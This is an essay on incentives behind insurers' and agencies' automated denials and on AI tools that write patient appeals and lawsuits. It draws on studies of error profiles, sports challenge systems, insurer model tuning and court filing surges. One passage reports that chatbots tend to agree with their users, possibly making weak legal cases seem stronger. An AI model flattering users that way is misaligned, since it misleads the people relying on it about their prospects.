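In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another who can't fully observe what it does. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat organizations that make decisions about people as agents of the public. This includes private companies when the law gives them duties to the public, such as not discriminating.

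They expect such agents to invest too little in good decisions when outsiders can't judge the quality, and to try too hard to avoid the errors most likely to be noticed or blamed on them. An official who releases a defendant may be blamed if that person commits another crime, but is much less likely to be blamed for jailing someone who would have done no harm.

Automation leaves these incentives in place and moves the discretion to the people who design or buy the system. Amazon, for example, developed software to screen job applications, partly to make hiring more neutral, but trained it on its own past hiring data, and the system disadvantaged women.

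Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at a system's error profile, which compares how often it wrongly refuses people with how often it wrongly approves them. A large excess of wrongful refusals suggests that the organization may be serving its own interests, but doesn't prove it, because society may prefer one kind of error. Criminal courts are supposed to let many guilty people go rather than convict an innocent one. For food stamps, it is probably worse to refuse a family in need than to pay one that isn't in need.

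The incentive can also be to approve too many people, if the decision-maker expects many complaints about refusals. The cost asymmetry therefore biases decisions against people only where complaining is so hard that most of them don't do it.

The inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage sampled only denials, so it cannot show whether insurers wrongly deny more requests than they wrongly approve. Combining its 13 percent error rate for denials from 2019 with the 2024 denial rate of 7.7 percent suggests that insurers wrongly deny about 1 percent of all requests. If slightly more than 1 percent of their approvals were wrong, the two kinds of error would be equally common.

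An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a system with an overall error rate of 10 percent is wrong about 3 percent of people in one group and 35 percent in another. They expect organizations to correct errors sooner for people with more influence, who are more likely to complain and appeal. Yaver's finding that less affluent people appeal less makes this plausible for health insurance, but it doesn't show that insurers' systems have become less accurate for those people.

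### What tennis officials did

Researchers can use sport to test how decision-makers react to appeals, because cameras can show whether each call was right, even when no one contests it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 professional tennis matches from before players could challenge line calls with 589 from after. In both periods, a camera system called Hawk-Eye tracked where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimeters.

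On the closest calls, officials changed which mistakes they made more than they improved their accuracy. Before challenges were introduced, they wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 millimeters out. Afterward, that error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate of wrongly calling "out" on balls that landed up to 20 millimeters in fell by 4.1 points.

This is probably because one of these mistakes is easier to correct. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the challenger wins the point. If the official wrongly calls it out, the call has already stopped the rally, and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument.

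This supports the idea that decision-makers shift toward the errors that cause them less trouble. But it doesn't fit the simplest version of the misalignment argument, in which they shift toward the errors that people don't challenge. Challenges corrected 33.8 percent of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls, so officials shifted toward the error that was more likely to be corrected.

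Their choice makes sense if what matters is the chance of a reversal multiplied by how unpleasant it is (a·r). On these figures, officials would prefer wrong "in" calls if having a wrong "out" call reversed were at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having a wrong "in" call reversed. An insurer might likewise worry more about a few expensive external reviews than about many routine internal appeals.

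The threat of review did not seem to make officials careless. Within 100 millimeters of the line, their overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, though the difference was not statistically significant. The mix of errors also changed, and whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm each kind does. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in officials' behavior made review more valuable unless a remaining wrong "in" call did roughly four times as much harm as a remaining wrong "out" call.

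Tournaments in the study did not adopt challenges at random, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments with matches from both periods, the shift was about 30 percent smaller and no longer statistically significant. The designers of an insurer's software may also respond much less to challenges than officials do, because officials are proved wrong in front of a full stadium.

In a newer example, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls in 2026, with an automated system making the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,447 challenges through August 24, 53.6 percent of them successful. Players also left unchallenged many calls that the system would have overturned.

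After a reversal, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge of the strike zone where they had been wrong, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. If professionals whom a machine has just corrected in public don't reliably stick to the change, an organization is unlikely to improve just because some of its decisions get reversed. A reversal won't change software unless somebody uses it to revise the rules or retrain the model.

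### Who gets a second chance

An organization can also choose which rejected people get a chance to change the outcome. In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, Olckers and Walsh (2026) study this choice for recourse, where people change their circumstances to get a different decision. Their main example is a program that Apple offers to only some of the people it rejects for its credit card. The program sets tasks, such as paying off debt, and Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 participants had been approved for the card.

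In Olckers and Walsh's model, a lender sees a score that gives the chance that an applicant will be profitable. If it can only accept or reject, it accepts when that chance is at least

L / (G + L)

where G is what it gains from a profitable applicant and L is what it loses on an unprofitable one. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5, the cutoff is 60 percent.

The lender can then also offer recourse. Completing the tasks makes an applicant more valuable, and unprofitable applicants find them harder, so the offer helps the lender tell the two apart. With the numbers in Olckers and Walsh's example, the lender's best policy is:

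| Chance that the applicant is profitable | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36.2% | Reject | Reject |
| 36.2% to 60% | Reject | Offer recourse |
| 60% to 66.1% | Accept | Offer recourse |
| Above 66.1% | Accept | Accept |

People in the second row gain a chance they did not have. Those in the third row used to be accepted outright and now have to complete burdensome tasks, which only about a quarter of them would do. People in the first row still get nothing, although they may need help the most.

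An insurer could do something similar by asking for more records before paying claims it used to pay immediately. Some patients would avoid a denial that way, while others would do extra paperwork and get the same result.

The model is theoretical and does not measure how common such policies are. It does show that a decision-maker acting only in its own interest would offer second chances where doing so benefits it, without any wish to harm the people it leaves out. Requiring lenders to offer recourse might not solve this, since they could respond by tightening their initial screening.

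### Misalignment or policy?

A skeptic could reply that an insurer saving money is neither hidden nor misaligned. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, and the reporter Maya Miller told PBS that the company considered this when deciding whether to add the autonomic nervous system test to PxDx. If so, people at Cigna added the test knowing that most patients would not appeal, and the software did what Cigna wanted.

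In cases like this, the skeptic is mostly right. Calling the software misaligned makes a business decision sound like a technical fault. The company's interests may still conflict with what its members paid for, but "conflict of interest" describes that well enough.

The word "hidden" fits better when the organization gains nothing from its errors, or would correct them if it knew. Its managers may sincerely want accurate decisions and still have a system that makes many wrong ones, because the system appears to work by every figure they look at.

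How an organization responds when it learns of its errors helps distinguish the two. HMRC changed its child benefit checks within weeks of noticing the problem, which suggests that it had not wanted to stop payments to eligible families. In Australia, the welfare department kept averaging incomes under Robodebt after a tribunal had explained why this was unlawful, so by then the practice was a policy, whatever it had been at the start. For insurers, the best evidence would be internal records of who knew the error rate, when they learned it and what they changed. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents about nH Predict, which may include some of this evidence.

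### Human reviewers had the same incentives

Organizations relied on people not appealing long before they had software to make decisions. According to testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025), the insurer's physician who was told that denials were okay because people could appeal worked for Elevance, had productivity targets, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each review, which was not always enough. This is one anonymous account, but it illustrates most of the misalignment argument without mentioning an algorithm.

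Software does change the scale of denials, as PxDx did by making small claims worth denying. A faulty rule also produces the same error in every case it covers, but an insurer that finds the rule can rerun all the old cases, whereas it could never rerun a tired reviewer's judgment.

To establish whether automation has raised the error rate, independent experts would have to review random samples of human and automated denials of the same kind of claim, issued under the same rules, without knowing which were which. Michigan's reviews of fraud findings come closest to this. The state reversed a much larger share of the fully automated findings than of those involving staff, but the cases were not alike, and staff had used the same faulty averaging in many of theirs.

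### When strict decisions are worth the errors

Every insurance plan has to refuse some claims, and money spent on care that isn't covered comes from everyone's premiums. Fraud against a benefits agency also takes money from the people who fund it. Preventing these losses may justify some wrong denials.

Suppose an insurer issues 100 denials of $200 each and 13 are wrong. It saves $20,000, of which $17,400 would have gone to care that the plan doesn't cover. The other $2,600 is owed to the 13 patients who were wrongly denied. Having a doctor spend ten minutes on every denial would cost $2,500, so even if this caught all the mistakes, it would barely be worth doing. If the claims were $2,000 each, the same $2,500 review would recover $26,000 for patients.

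So the argument for strictness is fairly good for small claims and weak for large ones, unless careful review costs far more than this. Strictness also makes the 13 patients pay for everyone else's lower premiums, probably without knowing it. Cofone and Strandburg would have the public, not the insurer, decide whether that is fair.

Comparing insurers could show how much strictness harms patients. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite the inspector general's finding that the company denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41 percent at 16 smaller insurers. If patients at a stricter insurer recover as well as similar patients elsewhere, the insurer is mainly refusing care they did not need, but if they do worse, it is saving money at their expense. Lower premiums at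 stricter insurers would support the claim that members share in the savings.

### Do insurers tune their models to people who won't appeal?

There is little direct evidence that the cost asymmetry is a hidden misalignment. The Cigna analysis shows that people used an expected appeal rate to decide what to automate, not that a model selected patients who were unlikely to appeal.

By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which denials of care after a hospital stay were most likely to be appealed and overturned, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. Internal emails described the aim as making the correct decision early enough to avoid an appeal.

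That is a reasonable goal, and such a model could spare some patients a wrong denial, but only those who resemble people who appeal. If two patients had equally strong cases but only one had a hospital that always fought denials, the model would flag that patient's case and might miss the other.

Later figures suggest that the company either never used such a model or did not use it well. According to the Senate letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the appealed skilled nursing facility denials in the inspector general's June 2024 data. If the company had been approving cases in advance when a denial was likely to be reversed, few such cases should have reached appeal, and the remaining appeals should have been weaker.

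The same figures show that reversals did not make the company noticeably more lenient. It denied 12.6 percent of requests for these facilities in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024. This is a rough comparison of a whole year with a single month, and the patients may have differed. Still, an insurer that loses practically every appeal and keeps denying requests at the same rate either is not learning from the reversals or does not regard them as mistakes.

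There is better evidence that insurers tune models to save money. In 2019, CVS tested two settings of a model that automatically approved hospital and nursing facility stays. It counted an approval as a mistake if its staff thought the request should have been denied. For its Medicare Advantage members, the stricter setting had a mistake rate of 1.5 percent and saved about $3.6 million, while the more generous one had a rate of 2.1 percent and lost more than $400,000. The model could not deny requests itself, but the test did not count valid requests that the stricter setting passed on to human reviewers, who might wrongly deny them. CVS also planned a model to predict the number of appeals, but never used it.

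The senators asked UnitedHealthcare for records that could answer more of this question, including records of how it uses algorithms and how many patients it denied again after they had won an appeal for similar care. The most useful records would show what outcome the developers trained each model to predict, whether the model used information about past appeals, and what the developers changed after reversals.

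Outsiders with a random sample of denials could test for the effect without those records by comparing, among claims of the same kind, the error rate for patients who were likely to appeal with the rate for those who were not. A higher rate for those unlikely to appeal would mean that the system makes more mistakes where they cost the insurer least. It would not prove that anyone designed the system that way, because correcting only the errors that people report can produce the same pattern.

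## Appeals written with AI

The cost asymmetry can hide wrong denials only while few people appeal. Since 2024, several companies and charities have offered AI tools that write appeals for patients, and some patients and doctors use general chatbots instead. These tools clearly lower c, the cost of appealing, in the condition p × V > c. Their makers say they also raise p, the chance of success, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

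### How a tool builds an appeal

The details vary, but an AI-assisted appeal usually goes like this:

1. The patient uploads the denial letter and answers questions about the illness and treatment. The software then explains the letter. In an invented example on GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step*, "Service not certified" becomes a sentence explaining that the plan wanted approval first and nobody had requested it.
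2. The software searches the patient's policy for the rule behind the denial. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, does this, according to the health magazine POZ.
3. It gathers medical studies, laws and past rulings that support the patient. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, relays an example from *Time* in which an insurer demands an X-ray before it will cover an MRI. If a California regulator has already overturned such a denial, the tool can reuse the regulator's wording.
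4. A language model drafts the letter. Claimable, a company based in Sacramento, needs 30 to 60 seconds for this, according to Corridor Business Journal's *AI-powered platform helps patients fight denied insurance claims* (2024).
5. Other AI models look for mistakes in the draft, and then the patient reads it.
6. Somebody files the appeal. Claimable sends it to the insurer by fax and mail, while GetMyYes leaves this to the patient.

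### Which costs fall and which remain

Neal Shah, a co-founder of Counterforce, estimates that an appeal takes a person 5 to 10 hours to prepare, according to CareYaya's *Fox News KTVU San Francisco covers AI to help patients*. Claimable says its customers can finish in half an hour or less. Both figures come from people promoting a tool, but software can speed up finding a rule in a long policy and writing a formal letter.

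A patient who uses AI to write an appeal may still need records and a supporting letter from the doctor, whose office has to find time to provide them. Most Americans with a denial can also ask for their claim file, which contains the insurer's notes and sometimes recordings of phone calls. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* generates the request in minutes, but the insurer has 30 days to answer it. The patient then has to wait for a decision on the appeal. Mrs. S, the Connecticut woman who fought six notices ending her nursing care, spent most of her 120 hours gathering information and talking to people. A letter-writing tool would have saved her little of that time. Shah has demonstrated a voice assistant called Maxwell that is supposed to handle phone calls with insurers.

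Suppose a tool cuts the time the patient with the $200 blood test needs for an appeal from four hours to two. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the appeal is worth $80. If the tool is free, the cost of appealing falls from $100 to $50, so the patient should appeal. If the tool charges $50, the cost is $100 again, so the patient should pay the bill instead. A $50 fee matters little when the claim is for a drug that costs thousands of dollars, but for small claims it can use up the entire saving.

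### Comparing the tools

Claimable charges $50 a case, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Unell gives a price of about $40, which may exclude the postage that Claimable charged separately when it launched. To keep the model from inventing sources, the company restricts it to a selected collection of medical studies, insurance law, earlier appeals and coverage policies. This limits Claimable to 28 conditions and 90 treatments, although adding a condition now takes days instead of months. In 2024, Claimable accepted only treatments that the Food and Drug Administration had approved for the patient's condition, except for certain rare diseases.

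Claimable's business model also favors expensive drugs. One early investor told Bloomberg that selling appeals to patients doesn't work at scale by itself. The company has signed deals with four drugmakers, which gain a sale when a patient wins. A drugmaker has good reason to pay for appeals over a drug that sells for tens of thousands of dollars a year, but few companies have a similar reason to pay for appeals over a $200 blood test.

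Counterforce is free and drafts appeals using the patient's own policy. It also copies state insurance regulators on appeals to alert them to patterns of denials, and Claimable is considering class actions when it finds such patterns. Exposing these patterns could be more valuable than the letters, because a patient contesting one denial cannot see them.

A general chatbot will help with any kind of denial, but the user has to supply the policy and the records, check the answer and file the appeal. It may also miss what the insurer is looking for. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) asked three models to write requests for approval without giving them the insurers' criteria. In 16 of the cases, the insurer required patients to try other treatments first. GPT-4o fully addressed that requirement in 8 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 15.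 This should be less of a problem in an appeal, because the denial letter is supposed to give the reason.

Doctors and hospitals start with an advantage because they already have the records and billing codes. A coordinator at a rheumatology practice in North Carolina told NBC News that she began getting same-day and next-day approvals after switching to Counterforce. AI developers sell to both sides. Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action* advertises Claude to providers for building stronger appeals and to insurers for processing them faster.

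Awan and Raza estimate that AI drafts could cut the time a doctor spends on each letter from 20–30 minutes to 5–10 minutes, saving an average practice 7 to 14 hours a week. The upper figure is too high, because doctors and their staff spent 13 hours a week on all their prior authorization requests in the American Medical Association's latest survey, including forms and phone calls that a drafting tool doesn't replace.

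### Success rates of 70 to 80 percent

The makers of these tools report high success rates. Claimable (2024) announced 80 percent in its pilot. According to IBTimes UK's *Claimable*, the company soon afterward claimed 87 percent, when it had processed fewer than 100 cases, and then over 85 percent on hundreds of appeals. By April 2026, about 4,000 patients had used the service and about three in four had won, according to *3rd player enters AI arms race* (2026).

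Counterforce's figures vary more. In May 2025, Shah said its tools raised the share of successful appeals from 40 percent to over 50 percent, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). ShiftShapers' *AI Declares War on Denials with Neal Shah* gives a success rate of over 70 percent, compared with a national average of 40 to 50 percent.

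These figures don't measure how much the tools help, because many appeals succeed without them. Insurers reversed 34 percent of appealed denials in marketplace plans in 2024 and 80.7 percent in Medicare Advantage. A tool that made no difference would have a 70 percent success rate if 77 percent of its users were in Medicare Advantage and the rest were in marketplace plans.

The Commonwealth Fund's survey of privately insured adults may be a better comparison for Claimable, which handles mostly drugs. Of those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 55 percent got the recommended care or an alternative approved. Claimable's rate is higher, at about 75 percent, but the company has chosen treatments backed by strong evidence, and its customers care enough about their cases to pay. It is also unclear how the companies count partial approvals, appeals still under way and customers who never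 report back.

The letter is often only part of the effort. Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) reports that Bryan Kopsick, 30, had taken Remicade for Crohn's disease since he was 12 when a new insurer, UnitedHealthcare, wanted him to try a cheaper treatment. In what appears to be the same case, the insurer relented within a day of Claimable contacting the patient's senator, his governor and the insurer's chief executive. Mark Cuban, an investor in Claimable, also emailed the head of the patient's employer and posted about the case on LinkedIn, and most patients can't count on help like this.

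iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) tells of a woman named Reisen who lost two appeals over the drug Concerta and won the third with an 11-page letter from Counterforce. But she had sent that letter to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator, so the regulator's involvement may have mattered more than the writing.

A tool could also lower the success rate of appeals while helping more people win. Suppose 100 people appeal without AI and 60 of them win. With a free AI tool, 65 of the same 100 win. Another 200 people with weaker cases also appeal, and 70 of them win. The success rate drops from 60 to 45 percent, but the number of people who get their care rises from 60 to 135.

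A randomized trial could avoid these problems by offering a tool to half of a group of people denied care and counting how many in each half eventually get it, including those who never appeal. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. There also seems to be no test in which reviewers judged appeals without knowing whether AI had written them.

### Wrong codes and misplaced citations

The closest available tests used letters requesting approval before any denial, and they measured the letters' quality, not insurers' decisions. The three models Awan and Raza tested wrote 135 letters about 45 invented patients. The models averaged between 11.69 and 11.98 on a 12-point scale covering medical accuracy, argument and tone. These scores may be slightly generous, because the manual audit checked for points the scoring software had wrongly withheld but not for points it had wrongly given.

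The letters were weaker on administrative details. None of GPT-4o's letters and only about half of the others included a billing code. Of the 135 letters, 12 specified how long the approval should last. A clinic can add these details from its own records, but a patient working alone may not know they are missing.

Awan and Raza found no invented medical facts in the letters, but they checked every drug, dose and citation in only five of them. Even if 45 percent of the letters had contained an invented fact, they would still have had a 5 percent chance of picking five without one (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The prompts also supplied the relevant medical history, whereas real records often have gaps that a model might fill with something false.

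*Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on 29 kidney cases and rated the reasoning as strong in 26 of the letters. But one letter cited a trial of an anemia drug to support a drug that controls phosphate, and another relied on data about the wrong kidney stone drug. The research was real in both cases, so a patient who only checked that it existed would not have noticed the mistake.

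Six of the 29 letters contained a wrong diagnosis code, usually for the wrong stage of kidney disease. A system like PxDx compares only codes, so a wrong one could cause another denial.

Shah claims that Counterforce's AI never makes up information, according to CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. The company's letters cite their sources so that people can check them. Claimable co-founder Veigulis says in *Revealed* that the company uses separate AI models to correct each draft and doesn't expect customers to be experts. But Veigulis also told the Corridor Business Journal that the customer's reading is the final check. A customer who needed software to understand the denial letter is unlikely to notice that a trial cited in the appeal tested the wrong drug.

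Some of these errors may do no harm. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* points out that some reviewers barely consider the letters, so an inaccurate one makes no difference. But a good letter would not help much with those reviewers either. The reviewers a good letter could persuade are also the most likely to notice a bad citation and distrust the rest of the letter.

### Medical records and who uses the tools

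An AI tool needs the patient's diagnosis, treatment history and insurance details to write a useful appeal. In 2023, *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, warned that public chatbots might keep users' text for training, and that entering protected patient information probably breached confidentiality. Patients may share their own records with anyone, but HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, mostly binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it may not cover what a patient types into a general chatbot.

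Claimable says that it complies with HIPAA, encrypts records and never sells customers' data. GetMyYes promises not to train AI on uploaded files and says it normally deletes guests' files within 24 hours. Customers have little way to check these promises. Medicare's website now lists *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps* that can connect to a person's health records after the person verifies their identity, and it advises people to check each app's privacy practices first.

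Patients sometimes disclose their medical information deliberately. Claimable lets customers copy an appeal to three other people, who can include legislators, officials and the patient's employer. An employer that pays for the health plan may be able to get a denial reversed, but sending it the appeal also reveals the patient's illness.

Few people seem to have used the specialized tools so far. Claimable served 4,000 patients in its first year and a half, while marketplace patients filed about 263,000 appeals in 2024 alone. Many people who let a denial stand don't know that they can appeal, so they are unlikely to search for a tool to help them. Organizations that patients already trust could reach some of them. Triage Cancer's *Health insurance claim form* offers cancer patients a free version of Counterforce's tool, and Kujan's *Denied but Not Defeated* recommends services like Claimable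 to patients of American College of Rheumatology members. Little is known about the income or education of the people who use these tools, so it is unclear whether the tools help less affluent patients, who appealed less often in Yaver's survey.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

The best evidence on what happens when AI makes legal writing cheap comes from lawsuits. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to 16.94 percent afterward. The average number of cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs rose 55 percent, from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter, while the number filed by lawyers fell 3 percent.

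The share was nearly flat before ChatGPT, then rose gradually, by about 3 percentage points a year, to 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the data. That fits the gradual spread of a new tool, but also any other cause that built up slowly after 2022, such as lawyers becoming more expensive or harder to find.

Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, filed by people without lawyers. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory," where self-representation had grown the most. The study flagged a complaint if it scored high on a combination of even sentence lengths, words typical of AI writing and varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high. After subtracting their share, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9 percent of the later complaints written freely instead of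 on a court form showed AI-like drafting.

The flagged complaints differed from other freely written ones of the same period:

| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived the filing fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
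| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The differences in fee waivers and wins were not statistically significant. Only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, so the 6.4 percent represents three wins. The data therefore show no improvement in the chance of winning, but they cannot rule out a moderate increase or decrease. The gap in dismissals is more reliable, though it covers only cases that have ended. Many recent cases are still pending, and weak cases tend to end first.

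These findings don't prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits or the additional dismissals. Cohen-Sasson could not observe who used AI, and the flag misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves. After a 55 percent increase, about 35 percent of self-represented cases are additional. Even if nobody would have filed the flagged complaints without AI, those complaints (13.9 percent) would account for only about two-fifths of the increase. The comparison is rough because the 13.9 percent covers two categories of cases, while the 55 percent covers all categories.

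Cohen-Sasson suggests three explanations for the dismissals. AI may add citations and formal language rather than the specific facts a court needs to find the claim plausible. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could make a weak case seem stronger to the person bringing it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but only the first would mean that AI did not improve the complaints themselves.

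Even with a higher dismissal rate, more people may be avoiding dismissal. Suppose 100 people would once have sued without a lawyer and 155 now do. At the lower dismissal rate, about 46 of the 100 would avoid dismissal. If all 155 faced the higher rate, about 60 would. The other 95 would have spent their time and perhaps a filing fee for nothing, and the courts would have had to read all 155 complaints.

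AI should be more useful for insurance appeals than for lawsuits. A plaintiff has to find a legal basis for the claim, choose the right court and describe facts that would amount to a violation, usually against a defendant with lawyers. A patient only has to show that one treatment meets one rule, and a doctor has normally already recommended it. Patients also start with a much better chance of winning, since even marketplace insurers reverse a third of the denials that patients appeal. A tool that finds the rule and identifies the missing record could therefore help substantially, but one that only makes the letter longer and more formal probably would not.

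Social Security cases, the federal cases most like benefit appeals, did not follow the general trend. They mostly challenge refusals of disability benefits, and the share of plaintiffs without lawyers fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Lawyers in these cases can usually take their fee from the back payments they win, so claimants may have had less need for a chatbot.

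## What happens to reviewers when appeals become cheap

Making appeals easier can correct many more mistakes, but someone has to read every appeal. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year, 13,000 of them are wrong, and reviewers reverse only wrong decisions. At first appealing is hard, so people contest only 1,000 decisions and reviewers reverse 500. Then AI makes appealing easy, so people contest 40,000 decisions and reviewers reverse 10,000.

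| | Costly appeals | Cheap appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Reversals | 500 | 10,000 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 25% |
| Share of wrong decisions corrected | 4% | 77% |
| Share of unappealed decisions that are wrong | 12.6% | 5% |
| Review time at 30 minutes per appeal | 500 hours | 20,000 hours |

Reviewers have corrected 20 times as many mistakes, with 40 times the work, so the halved overturn rate does not necessarily mean that people are abusing the system. If each review costs $50, the 39,000 additional appeals cost $1.95 million and correct 9,500 mistakes, at about $205 each. That is slightly too much to spend correcting a $200 bill, but very little for a $16,000 stay in a nursing facility.

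These benefits depend on the agency paying for the extra reviews. If it still has only 500 hours of reviewers' time a year, it can either give each appeal 45 seconds and miss many of the mistakes, or keep spending 30 minutes on each and take 40 years to finish.

An appeal also becomes weaker evidence that the decision was wrong. People with wrong decisions are 6.7 times as likely to appeal as people with correct ones when appealing takes hours of work, but only 2.2 times as likely when it takes little effort, since few people put hours into a case they expect to lose. Reviewers also learn less from the letter itself. Legal citations used to suggest that the writer had a lawyer or had spent days on the case, but a chatbot can now add them in a minute.

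Cheap appeals make it harder to tell which appeals are strong, but the agency learns more about its own accuracy, and its mistakes become much harder to overlook. When appeals are costly, reversals show only that at least 0.5 percent of its decisions were wrong. When appeals are cheap, that minimum rises to 10 percent, close to the actual error rate of 13 percent.

### The search for surges

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that substantially strains a government service. They looked for examples as follows:

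1. They chose 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and tax.
2. For each country and area, a language model searched the web for services that AI might be flooding. It suggested 2,288 in total.
3. Schmitz passed 2,210 of these on to other language models, which researched each one and recommended keeping or dropping it.
4. Schmitz then made the final decision. A case had to have a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change.

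This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as news outlets, did so in the other 26. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. In most cases, people used AI to write the text and then submitted it themselves.

The data cannot prove that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases include figures on request volume, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. A recession or a change in the law can also increase requests. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for many independent sources making the same mistake. But officials read the same news about AI, so their judgments are not fully independent. The search also kept only surges that somebody had blamed on AI.

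The study could also have missed many cases. A rambling letter with invented court rulings is easy to recognize as AI writing, but a form that AI filled in looks like any other form. Schmitz and colleagues do not try to estimate how common flooding is, and they describe the effects so far as moderate.

### Urgent applications in German courts

Germany's social courts handle disputes over benefits, pensions and public health insurance, and they charge claimants nothing. In *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung reports that urgent applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, rose 55 percent in 2025, and it attributes only part of the rise to AI. Schmitz and colleagues report the 55 percent more broadly, as a rise in caseload that some social courts largely blame on AI.

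People file urgent applications to ask a judge for a provisional ruling when they can't wait for a full case, which often takes more than a year. Ordinary claims in the state rose much less than urgent applications, by 9.3 percent to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). That was still fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021.

The social court in Duisburg received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705 the year before (Sozialgericht Duisburg, *Pressebericht 2025*, 2026). The court says much of the evidence points to AI as a major cause. The rise began in the second half of the year, and many applicants had no lawyer. Their submissions were often extremely long and sometimes relied on laws or rulings that do not exist.

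AI was probably not the only cause. A regional authority had changed how it approves assistants for disabled children in daycare, and most of the resulting disputes were urgent applications. The court also had fewer judges, which accounted for about a third of the 21 percent rise in new cases per full-time judge, from 306 to 369.

The courts mostly coped in 2025. In Duisburg, the average length of an ordinary case fell from 14.8 to 13.7 months, and urgent cases took about as long as before. Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports that the court reduced its backlog by 1.4 percent even though it received 11 percent more cases.

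The pressure has increased since then. *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026) reports that courts in the state of Hesse received 46 percent more cases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Nationwide, urgent applications against job centers, the offices that pay basic income support, rose 125 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to two advocacy groups and a lawyers' association cited in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026). In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), that the growth in urgent cases could bring the courts to a standstill.

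Nobody has measured AI's share of the increase. The German government told parliament in May that it had no reliable figures showing a recent rise in AI-written filings (Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026)). The president of Hesse's higher social court also points to a weak economy and rising living costs, which lead more people to claim benefits.

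### Valid claims or weak filings?

A surge in appeals could mean that more people with good cases are able to pursue them. Germany has only 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to figures members of parliament cited in questions to the government. In Hesse, people on basic income support struggle to find a lawyer because the fees are so low, so some now use a chatbot instead.

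Job centers do make many mistakes. About a third of the lawsuits against them that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, according to the groups that Sell cites. So did a quarter to a third of the objections filed directly with the job centers. An error or omission by the job center was the reason for 51 percent of the successful objections.

The current number of cases is also not unusually high. Disputes over basic income support in Hesse rose 42 percent in 2025, to 4,927, but the courts there received 6,793 in 2016, before people had chatbots to help them. The increase could partly be a return to earlier normal levels.

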